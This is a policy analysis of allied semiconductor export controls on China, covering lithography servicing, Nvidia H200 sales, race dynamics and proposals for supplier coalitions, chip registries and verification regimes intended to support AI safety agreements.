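Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly since the controls began. Three were among the world's 20 largest in 2025, up from one in 2022, and Naura, which makes etching and deposition machines, had climbed from eighth place to fifth, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). Domestic tools made up 35% of the equipment in Chinese chip factories in 2025, up from 25% in 2024, according to DigiTimes figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. These figures may describe new purchases, since a ten-point rise in one year is more plausible for purchases than for all installed equipment.

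Controls plausibly helped Chinese toolmakers by giving them customers. The possibility of losing Lam's support at any moment gives factory managers a strong reason to try unproven Chinese machines, which they would have little reason to risk if they could count on buying from Lam. Beijing also reportedly requires chipmakers to fill at least half of any new capacity with domestic equipment.

The committee replies that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. China's plan for it dates from 2015, and the country had put $52 billion into its main chip investment fund in two rounds before 2022. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% by 2023. The committee adds that the toolmakers may already have as much money as they can use, in which case stricter controls would not speed them up.

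The timing of the 2015 plan is strong evidence that controls did not create the ambition. The argument about money is weaker because a new toolmaker learns by running its machines in a customer's factory, and no subsidy can fully replace that experience.

Differences between types of equipment suggest that controls speed up China's switch to domestic equipment mainly where it was already feasible. Between 2019 and 2024 China gained market share in six segments, including etching, deposition and testing, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Lithography was not among them, although it has been under the tightest controls for the longest time.

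Matching rules would therefore have had mixed results. A Japanese ban on exporting etching machines would have given Naura some of the orders that went to Tokyo Electron, which is a fair argument for Japan's caution. But Tokyo Electron's sales gave Chinese factories better machines in the meantime, and Chinese engineers something to copy. Patel and colleagues say Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools, partly to take them apart and copy them.

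Chinese toolmakers also depend on foreign parts. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that Europe and Japan can supply many of the components that blacklisted Chinese firms can no longer get from America. Limits on those components would slow Chinese toolmakers' efforts to replace foreign machines, so the objection that controls create demand for Chinese machines largely doesn't apply.

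### What ending servicing would do

According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. Some experts expect advanced machines in China to stop within a year if the two companies withdraw. ASML is also upgrading its repair centre in Beijing. It applied for American licences to send items to that repair business and to two restricted chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn, but BIS had approved none of the applications the committee reviewed.

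Chinese factories could still hire the local engineers who already do most of the work on the machines, though not the specialists ASML flies in for some jobs. What the local engineers could do would be limited without ASML's software and spare parts, so how long the machines last probably depends mainly on the supply of parts.

AI chip production needs few lithography machines. By the arithmetic above, SMIC's 60,000 advanced wafers a month would need about 24 immersion machines, or perhaps twice that if the assumptions are too generous. China bought more than half of the lithography machines ASML sold in 2024 alone, so it owns far more than that and could strip some for parts to keep the most important ones running. An industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese factories already reuse consumable parts from one machine to repair another. They can't do this indefinitely, because different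 models don't share every part and the parts that wear out first are wearing out on all the machines.

Machines would probably get worse before they stopped working. Suppose poor maintenance cut each machine's throughput by a third, and the share of working phone chips fell from 70% to 60% because successive exposures lined up less precisely. Lower precision hurts large chips more, so the share of working Ascend 950 dies would fall from 35% to about 22%. With the lower throughput included, the same machines would make 57% fewer AI chips.

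Even so, Huawei's supply of AI chips might not fall at first. At the yields used here, its 1.5 million chips in 2026 would take about 11,000 wafers a month, roughly a fifth of SMIC's advanced capacity. If total output halved, the Chinese government could tell SMIC to make fewer phone chips and keep up production of AI chips.

A halt to servicing in 2027 would therefore probably not stop Chinese AI chip production within a year. It would hurt phone makers and older factories first, then limit AI chips in the later 2020s, when CXMT's memory should no longer be the tightest constraint. AI chip production could suffer sooner if a part that only ASML can supply fails on many machines at once. Nobody outside ASML and its customers knows how many of those parts China has in stock.

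## Do the concessions weaken the safety proposals?

The allies' concessions have mainly weakened efforts to deny China AI chips. Most of that harm is still to come, because China doesn't yet have enough memory to turn all its chipmaking capacity into AI chips. The concessions have done less damage to proposals for tracking chips, verifying limits on training, or rewarding countries that join an agreement. Continued servicing may even help with tracking and rewards.

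### What each concession affects

| Concession | Denial | Knowing where chips are | Verifying a limit | Rewards for joining | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed machine controls | Little harm so far, moderate later | Moderate harm | Little harm | Little harm | Good on sales, weak on which factories benefited |
| Continued servicing | Possibly large harm by the late 2020s | Possible help | Little harm | Possible help | Expert estimates that nobody has tested |
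| Exemptions for Korean factories | Little harm, mostly through Wuxi | None | None | None | Good on legal terms, weak on skills reaching Chinese firms |
| Country exemptions from US rules | Moderate harm | None directly | Possible help | Possible help | Good on sales, speculative on goodwill |
| Licences traded for investment | None at Dalian | None | Little harm | Little harm | One exchange, which failed |

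When engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron service a Chinese factory's machines, they see which ones it has and how hard it runs them. A chip registry would need this information to check the factory's declared output. Members of an agreement could also threaten to withhold servicing from a country that stayed out, but they would lose that threat once the companies had left. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government, however, is known to collect such information for a registry or to have planned to use servicing this way.

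The country exemptions left decisions about timing and servicing to The Hague and Tokyo, so the harm from the exemptions overlaps with the harm from delays and servicing. The exemptions may also have preserved some goodwill. Inspectors would need Dutch and Japanese officials to share shipment records, and officials whom Washington had overruled might do so grudgingly.

The Korean factories matter least because none of them makes AI processors or HBM. Washington gave up nothing at Dalian, so the only possible harm is to its credibility. Washington showed more clearly that export licences have a price when it decided to take a share of Nvidia's Chinese sales.

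### Chips outside any future agreement

Critics of the delays can argue that today's controls are the start of a treaty and that every gap weakens it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) describes the October 2022 controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime for AI chips that relies on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Belfield would develop this regime into a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with an international AI agency helping to monitor compliance. Barnett's proposal to keep chipmaking machines in countries likely to accept verification follows the same reasoning.

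With enough memory, one immersion machine could support the production of chips equivalent to about 300,000 H100s a year. At that rate, it could support production of the equivalent of about 390 H100s in less than half a day. That many hidden H100s could break the draft treaty's ceiling in 100 days.

But these numbers also weaken the claim that *every* delay reduces safety. China already owns hundreds of lithography machines. If a few hours of one machine's output is enough to defeat the treaty, thirty more machines hardly change the danger. Whether China joins and lets inspectors into its factories matters much more. For denial, each extra machine does matter, because it adds to China's output and so narrows the gap with the United States.

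The argument is stronger for servicing. Ending servicing could leave China with fewer working machines than it has now, which new export controls can't do.

### Washington's sales of the H20 and H200

The European complaint about Nvidia's sales to China has some force, as the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate for 3 million H200s suggests.

The dispute began with the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's peak speed but faster memory, so it is poor for training models but good for running them. Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the Commerce Department began requiring licences that month. In July the administration told Nvidia it would grant licences, and in August it approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the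 quarter that ended in October.

The H200 is far more useful for training, since it matches the H100's peak speed and has more memory. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could ship it to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, on several conditions:

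- The exports must not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries.

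The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The volume limit was so loose that if American customers had bought 2 million H200s (an invented figure), Nvidia could have sent China 1 million, which is more computing power than Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Customer screening was also a weak safeguard, because it relied on the buyer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes the general point that export controls assume officials can check how buyers use chips after a sale, but don't give them the means to do it.

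Beijing limited the sales more than these conditions did. Before the January rule, the White House adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that shipments so far were "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

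Some deliveries followed in August under case-by-case Chinese import licences. Washington had approved about ten buyers, each reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $18 billion, far more than the sales Kress reported, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the count is too high.

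Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block licences for advanced chips that it doesn't ban outright. That would make H200 sales harder to resume, though not impossible.

A rough calculation turns these volumes into time. Suppose Chinese developers had 2.8 million H100-equivalents, ChinaTalk's central estimate, and that the computing power used in leading training runs grows fivefold a year. Then:

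years of progress gained = ln(new stock ÷ old stock) ÷ ln 5

| H200s reaching Chinese developers | What the number represents | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | $2.4 billion of sales at $30,000 each | about a week |
| 600,000 | the chips reportedly held in Hong Kong | about six weeks |
| 1 million | ten buyers with 100,000 each | about ten weeks |
| 3 million | the Council on Foreign Relations' case | over five months |

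The calculation treats all computing power as equally useful and ignores better algorithms. The result also depends on the starting stock. Across ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, the gain from 3 million chips varies from under four months to just over seven.

Allied delays in restricting chipmaking machines had probably given China few extra AI chips by 2026, so the critics are right that Washington's approvals of chip sales put more at risk in the short term. But allied servicing of the machines already in China could matter as much later. Suppose domestic chips provide half of China's computing power by 2029, and ending servicing would have halved that amount. China's total would then have been a quarter lower, a setback of about nine weeks. Chips also become obsolete within several years, whereas a lithography machine can keep making new ones for decades.

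Chip sales also harm tracking less than sales of chipmaking machines do. A licensed H200 has a known buyer and an American designer that can add location software. Washington has no similar leverage over a Huawei chip made on an ASML machine.

Smuggling and renting may already have mattered more than either. Every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In the same article, the export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens suggests that the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. The November rule on remote access is meant to stop this, but it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). Officials will have trouble confirming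 that chips bought to recommend videos don't also train language models.

### Does denial make AI more dangerous?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs that would justify an American race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would bring decisive military power, a government that expected to lose might attack first. Racing would also leave both sides less time to make sure they could control what they built. Katzke and Futerman favour cooperation instead.

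Their argument concerns racing in general, but chip controls could make a race worse if Beijing concludes that Washington means to keep China permanently behind. The Dutch MP Laurens Dassen and Sastry and colleagues warn that denying China chips also pushes it to build its own supply chain. Verification would then be harder, because inspectors would have to trust security features in chips from two rival industries or work without such features.

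A law that fixes controls in place may also leave negotiators with less to offer. ChinaTalk writes that the Trump administration is trying to reach an agreement with Xi Jinping on issues including AI, and sees it as an advantage of the MATCH Act that Beijing couldn't bargain for chipmaking machines. But the Act would make it hard for an American president to offer those machines in return for a Chinese limit on AI training.

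The usual reply is that a lead allows time for caution. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that withholding chips and chipmaking machines from autocracies gives democracies a buffer they can use to build powerful AI more carefully. Amodei has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

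A model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), has room for both effects. In a simple version, two developers each choose a level of caution between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that their AI is safe if they win. More caution means slower work. The leader starts ahead by *d*. Each developer values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how hostile they are. If the leader chooses caution *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own caution to just below *s* − *d*. It will let the leader win as long as

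(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − *d*, or *s* ≤ *d* ÷ *e*

The most caution the leader can exercise is therefore its lead divided by the hostility. With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, the maximum is 0.4. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.3 and change nothing else, the maximum rises to 0.6. If they also raise hostility to 0.75, it falls back to 0.4, and any greater hostility leaves the world worse off than before the controls.

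The model leaves out treaties and assumes that each side knows how far along the other is. Under these assumptions, denying chips helps only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases hostility. Nobody has good measurements of how much hostility chip controls add, and China's quarrels with Washington over tariffs and Taiwan would make the controls' effect hard to isolate.

### Is the lead spent on safety?

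In the model, the leader uses its whole lead to be more cautious. But in practice American developers also race one another, and one that slows down may lose to a domestic rival long before a Chinese company catches up.

US chip rules give American developers a lead without requiring them to use it for testing or to slow down. The H200 rule, for example, made sure that American customers got their chips first but didn't require any safety measures from them.

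The lead still has value, because a government with a year's lead could later order a six-month pause and remain ahead. A government with no lead would find that order much harder to defend. The best argument for denying chips is that it keeps this option open, but the argument weakens the longer the option goes unused. A concession that shortens the lead by a few weeks does little harm to safety if American companies would have used those weeks to go faster.

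### Was a separate Chinese supply chain coming anyway?

Beijing recently kept most of Nvidia's H200 chips out of China, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. This makes it harder to argue that selling AI chips to China now would keep it dependent on American ones.

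But Beijing made that choice after three years of American controls and two abrupt changes of policy on the H20. It wanted its own chip industry well before the controls, but if it had never lost access to foreign chips, it might not have given up so much to build one quickly.

China's chip supply chain is also far from independent of foreign suppliers. Denying China foreign equipment probably sped up its switch to domestic etching and deposition machines, but its chipmakers still need foreign lithography machines and parts.

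Denial seems to have had some effect on the growth of a rival supply chain, but to say it created one is too strong. Allied governments still have some influence over how independent that supply chain becomes, mainly through lithography, parts and servicing.

### Do controls last longer when allies agree to them?

Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines have been steadier than American rules on chips. Both countries have extended their controls since 2023, and neither is known to have repealed one. Washington, meanwhile, reversed itself on the H20, eased its policy on the H200 and withdrew its restriction on chip-design software.

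This comparison makes the allies look somewhat better than it should, because Washington hasn't loosened its controls on machines either. Any government may find controls on machines easier to keep than controls on chips, since a chip sale brings in money at once while the harm from a machine sale takes years to appear.

History gives consent modest support, since CoCom lasted more than four decades and Reagan's pipeline sanctions less than a year.

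Even partners that willingly agree to controls can abandon them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a shared list of restricted countries, with an international authority in effect issuing the licences, and concludes that such a system would be difficult to protect from a member that later decides to break it.

The United States is relying more on threats. Stan writes that under the November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or Entity List designations. Threats may be enough to stop a few large companies from selling machines, but they are less likely to work for a registry or an inspection regime, which needs allied officials to look for problems and report them.

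### Is AI safety a stated aim?

Most published texts from these negotiations give military reasons for restricting chips or machines, and none is known to cite the danger of losing control of an AI system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of additional export controls* (2022) cites China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. It mentions AI as something that could improve Chinese military planning, weapons and surveillance.

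The allies give narrower versions of the same reasons. The explanatory memorandum to the 2023 Dutch order refers to advanced weapon systems and weapons of mass destruction, according to Mayer Brown (2023). *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) again cites advanced military applications. The Japanese minister says the aim is to stop advanced chips from being converted to military use (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)*, 2023). The January 2023 understanding is unpublished and could contain further reasons, but nothing the three governments did afterwards suggests that it does.

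The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, came closest to a safety aim. It warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and support powerful cyberattacks. These safety concerns are about people misusing AI rather than AI escaping human control. The rule also created an export control on the weights of some advanced models. Washington never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights, Morrison Foerster notes.

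The Trump administration's texts put more weight on American leadership. Kessler said that selling the H200 under conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The press release for the November rule calls the chips "super intelligence" technology, but it mentions only a threat to US national security and no danger from superintelligence itself (BIS).

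The United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all know about the danger. They signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned of possible problems in controlling advanced AI, but they have kept that discussion separate from their talks on chips.

If the Netherlands withholds a machine for military reasons, that machine can't make chips for training a dangerous model either, so the missing safety aim doesn't change what the controls do today. It does affect how officials decide which sales to refuse. A Chinese company planning an enormous civilian training run could pass Japan's test of military use, however dangerous its model might be.

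The missing aim also limits what Washington can expect of its allies. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to help keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons, but not to trace chips, inspect data centres or restrict training, so they can decline to do those things without breaking a promise.

The concessions could undermine the safety proposals most if relations with China improved. The military case for the controls would then weaken, and allied companies would press to sell again, as happened under CoCom in the 1950s. But the United States and China would also need better relations to agree on limits to AI training. The allies might therefore start relaxing their controls just when a safety agreement that depends on them became possible.

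## Which terms could win supplier cooperation and also serve safety?

Anyone who wants shipment records or access to data centres from the allies will have to offer terms that answer their objections about sovereignty, lost sales, Chinese retaliation and rivals that keep selling. Lawyers and think tanks have proposed answers to most of these objections, though few had AI safety in mind.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement can't easily do it

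The existing forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, whose 42 members share a list of arms and dual-use goods. That list remains the foundation of European export controls, according to Institut Montaigne's *Semiconductors*. Members can change it only by consensus, and Russia has vetoed updates since 2022, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*. Listing an item doesn't oblige members to refuse a sale. Each member decides on its own licences, and the others have no tools to make it conform, as CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* explains.

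Governments can get around Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Netherlands and Japan have both controlled items outside the Wassenaar list since 2023, so CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* goes too far in claiming that they cannot. In May 2024 EU ministers discussed a plan to let member states adopt controls that Russia had vetoed, an approach that CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* calls "Wassenaar minus one". In 2025 the European Commission put the most precise immersion lithography machines on the EU's own list.

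The bigger problem for AI safety is that Wassenaar's members agree on which goods need an export licence but don't count the chips a factory makes or check where those chips are running. China, which any serious limit on AI training would have to include, isn't a member.

### A standing body of supplier states

Just Security's article proposes a "CoCom 2.0", named after the Cold War committee, for the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. It would first cover chipmaking machines and later the rest of the supply chain. The STRIDE Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would require the State Department to seek shared objectives with allies, including on photoresists and specialty gases. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Wolf and Weinstein's *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed*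 had already called for a new regime of core allies.

A standing body would answer the Dutch objection about sovereignty, because Dutch officials would help write the rules and Dutch law would enforce them. Washington would then have no reason to apply its own law to ASML. Just Security adds that China could no longer invoke its new regulations against companies that obey foreign laws it considers improper. This claim is optimistic, since Beijing has other ways to punish a government for controls imposed under that government's own law.

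The body would cost little to run, but the United States would lose some freedom of action. If the United States wanted a say over Dutch servicing licences, the Dutch would presumably want a say over Nvidia's sales to China. A unanimity rule like CoCom's would also let a single member block any new control.

The short deadline is another difficulty. The MATCH Act allows 150 days for negotiations, while Wassenaar took almost three years to negotiate, as James Lewis notes in CEPA's *The MATCH Act and Multilateral Cooperation*. Lewis, who doubts that chips are a chokepoint at all, thinks the threat in the Act puts the talks at a severe disadvantage, especially with Europeans who worry more about Russia than China. Just Security's article instead treats the MATCH Act as the threat that complements STRIDE's incentives.

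### Paying for lost sales

Washington's think tanks are more willing to ask allied suppliers for sacrifices than to propose compensation. In the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Fedasiuk and Torres call for a "binding, public, multilateral agreement" on lithography and want to end servicing of the more capable immersion machines in China. They accept that ASML might lose revenue and that China would probably retaliate, but propose no compensation for either.

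The US can offer allies better trade terms in return for cooperation. A US agreement with Taiwan offers better access to the American market, and its Article 5.2 obliges Taiwan to write the Foreign Direct Product Rule into its own export law. Just Security suggests similar deals with other allies. These deals, like tariff relief for cars, would not necessarily compensate the toolmaker.

A proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, comes closer to replacing the lost orders, although its purpose is to reduce dependence on Chinese chips. Kilcrease and Gertz describe a binding agreement under which governments would keep ordinary Chinese chips out of public purchasing but leave their public purchasing markets open to one another. If that led chipmakers to build more factories outside China, ASML and Tokyo Electron could equip them. Governments would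 pay more for some chips. The new orders might also arrive slowly and be too small to matter, because most ordinary chips go into private companies' products.

No government or institute is known to have proposed a shared fund that pays toolmakers directly. ASML's finance chief expects a full servicing ban to cut operating income by 16% to 17%, which would be roughly €1.8 billion a year on 2025 figures if operating income is about a third of sales. Several governments could afford to split that amount, but the fund would be harder to defend politically because taxpayers would be supporting a company with record sales. The payments would also need an end date, since nobody could say how many machines China would have bought without the restrictions as its own machines improved.

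### Sharing the cost of retaliation

China can punish one ally at a time to deter the others. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty among countries other than the superpowers. Its members would agree in advance on which acts trigger which penalties, then impose them in unison, so that any retaliation falls on the whole coalition rather than on one member. The same arrangement could help with chip controls. It would suit Japan, which fears for its mineral supply, and the Netherlands, after the Nexperia dispute. That dispute also shut down Honda plants in Mexico, according to CSIS, so other countries have an interest too.

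But although acting together spreads the blame, China could still cut off minerals to Japan alone, and Japan would then need shared stockpiles, money or a joint response. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is the closest thing to a guarantee of such help, but it protects only EU members, and Innovation Origins describes a debate over whether it even applies to ASML's case. Promising help would cost the other allies nothing until China acted, but could then cost them a great deal, so an ally would have to trust them to pay.

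### Common start dates and conditional exemptions

Staggered start dates let Chinese firms stockpile machines. If all supplier states acted on the same day, as the proposed middle-power treaty would require, no company would lose orders to a rival in a country that acted later.

Interviews with former American and Dutch officials, reported in Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, suggest that a common timetable would not be enough, though. The two governments had fully agreed the schedule for the January 2023 deal in advance, which also weakens the case that the delay was a late concession to the Dutch. ASML then reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. The volume surprised even the Dutch government, and one American official said the commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced".

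The agreement apparently needed both a deadline and a limit on deliveries before it. Toolmakers would lose their last rush of sales under such a limit. To avoid warning Chinese buyers, Tokyo would also have to shorten or skip a public consultation like the one it held in 2023.

Exemptions could require inspections as well as expiry dates. Washington's annual licences for the Korean factories in China leave the companies unable to plan and have no connection to AI safety. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI* suggests a better condition in its notes to a draft treaty. Members that accepted monitoring could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, while non-members could buy none. Chipmaking machines would get no such presumption, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Toolmakers could still sell to approved factories in member countries, including China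 if it joined.

If a member withdrew, servicing would be the remaining means of control over its machines, because immersion lithography machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute. A government could therefore make each maintenance visit conditional on the factory's production reports.

### Help with tracking chips

According to the same treaty notes, monitoring should start with HBM production, processor die fabrication, packaging, testing, server assembly and EUV machines. Apart from server assembly, most of this happens in South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, so an American law could not monitor it well without their help. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) builds on the same idea, combining traceable chips, technical limits and regulators with legal authority into a "Compute Pause Button" that could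 stop training runs above an agreed threshold.

CNAS (2026) recommends location verification and tighter HBM controls to keep scarce chips away from smugglers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that built-in American tracking could send buyers in Europe, Asia and the Middle East to suppliers without it. Few of those suppliers can match Nvidia today, so the risk is mostly long-term. Allies might object less to a registry they ran jointly than to one run by the Commerce Department. Even a joint registry would miss chips made in China unless Beijing took part.

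### Pax Silica as a test

Washington has already gathered many of the governments that a standing body would need. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and The National (2026) counted 24 member countries by late June. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia joined before the Netherlands. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the EU and Taiwan also take part.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little. They express a wish to work together on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and investment. On export controls, they only recognise the importance of "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies. The word "respective" means that each government keeps its own rules. The declaration does not list controlled goods, require members to refuse licences, or promise compensation or help against retaliation.

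It contains no AI safety obligation either. Members call trustworthy AI systems essential to their security, but don't commit to testing models, reporting large clusters or limiting training. At the June summit, 35 economies also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which supports "pro-innovation regulation" and wider access to computing power, aims that are closer to the opposite of a cap on training.

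Science|Business reported that when a journalist asked whether Pax Silica would mean curbing exports to China, an official did not answer directly. It also quoted an analyst who called the initiative "largely symbolic". Bean is more hopeful but concedes that the initiative has few tangible results.

Pax Pass, a planned logistics system for valuable AI goods shipped through Panama, might help with tracking. Bean thinks its real-time data could help enforce controls on AI chips, but AI processors usually travel by air, so Panama is an unlikely place to find them. The second phase may be more useful because it could include Indonesia, one of the countries where BIS now requires licences because it fears diversion.

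The Netherlands attended the launch but didn't sign. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU splits on US-led initiative* that EU governments were still divided in April 2026, with some eager for access to AI chips and others afraid of a new American export control regime. Sjoerdsma signed on 23 June, the same day as the European Commission, and said it was crucial to move together with European partners. According to Gore-Langton, the cabinet also hoped that looking like a reliable partner would persuade Congress that the existing limits on ASML were enough.

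Signing the non-binding Pax Silica text was an easy way to seek concessions, but it doesn't seem to have achieved much. Congressional leaders have since agreed to put the MATCH Act in the defence bill. Negotiators did soften the servicing ban, but no public evidence links that change to Pax Silica. In early December the Dutch parliament was still writing to Congress to oppose the MATCH Act, arguing that it could undermine the technological advantage Washington wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

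### Could suppliers set safety terms for Washington?

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would monitor all large chip clusters, including American ones, but it relies on the United States and China to lead. Others have suggested that the suppliers could apply pressure themselves. A 2022 Slow Boring column noted that governments could require ASML to sell only to chipmakers that accept certain rules, but it didn't say what those rules should be.

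At a protest of about 25 people in Amsterdam, the campaign group PauseAI (2025) called on the Dutch government to bar ASML from supplying customers unless they commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept independent verification and demand the same of their own customers. ASML's customers include TSMC, so the condition would pass down to Nvidia and the American AI companies.

The middle-power treaty is the most developed version. Members would withhold AI hardware from any country outside a verification system, including superpowers, and escalate to sanctions and embargoes if that country continued dangerous research. The treaty would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU, Japan and South Korea together have a little over a fifth of world GDP but less than 8% of the population, so they would need India, or several other populous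 countries that have little to do with making chips.

A post from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that allies trade chips for guaranteed access to American frontier models. They could also demand transparency, a slowdown, and "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington cut them off. The plan is meant mainly to protect the allies' independence and partly to restrain the AI race. However, the allies' ultimate threat would be to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, and carrying it out could speed up the race.

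No government is known to have made such a demand, and the Dutch experience suggests why. Dylan argues that a supplier has real leverage only if its product is hard to replace, cutting off supply would hurt the leading power more than the supplier, and the supplier can survive the escalation that follows. ASML meets only the first condition. It depends on American light sources, chips and software, and the Netherlands depends on the United States in other ways. None of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for not using the Foreign Direct Product Rule sooner. They mostly held back out of commitment to alliances, which a different administration may not share.

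Washington also prefers to deal with one capital at a time, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. A coalition would be harder to divide, but guywj points out in *The Future's Not Set* that nobody has really tried one. A joint cut-off of Dutch lithography, Korean memory and Taiwanese foundry services would stop most production of American AI chips. However, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence, so a coalition might fall even further short of Dylan's third condition than the Netherlands does alone.

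Seoul would be more likely to succeed with a smaller request than with a threat. In return for helping with a chip registry, it could ask that large American data centres report to the registry too. Washington would give up some secrecy but no computing power.
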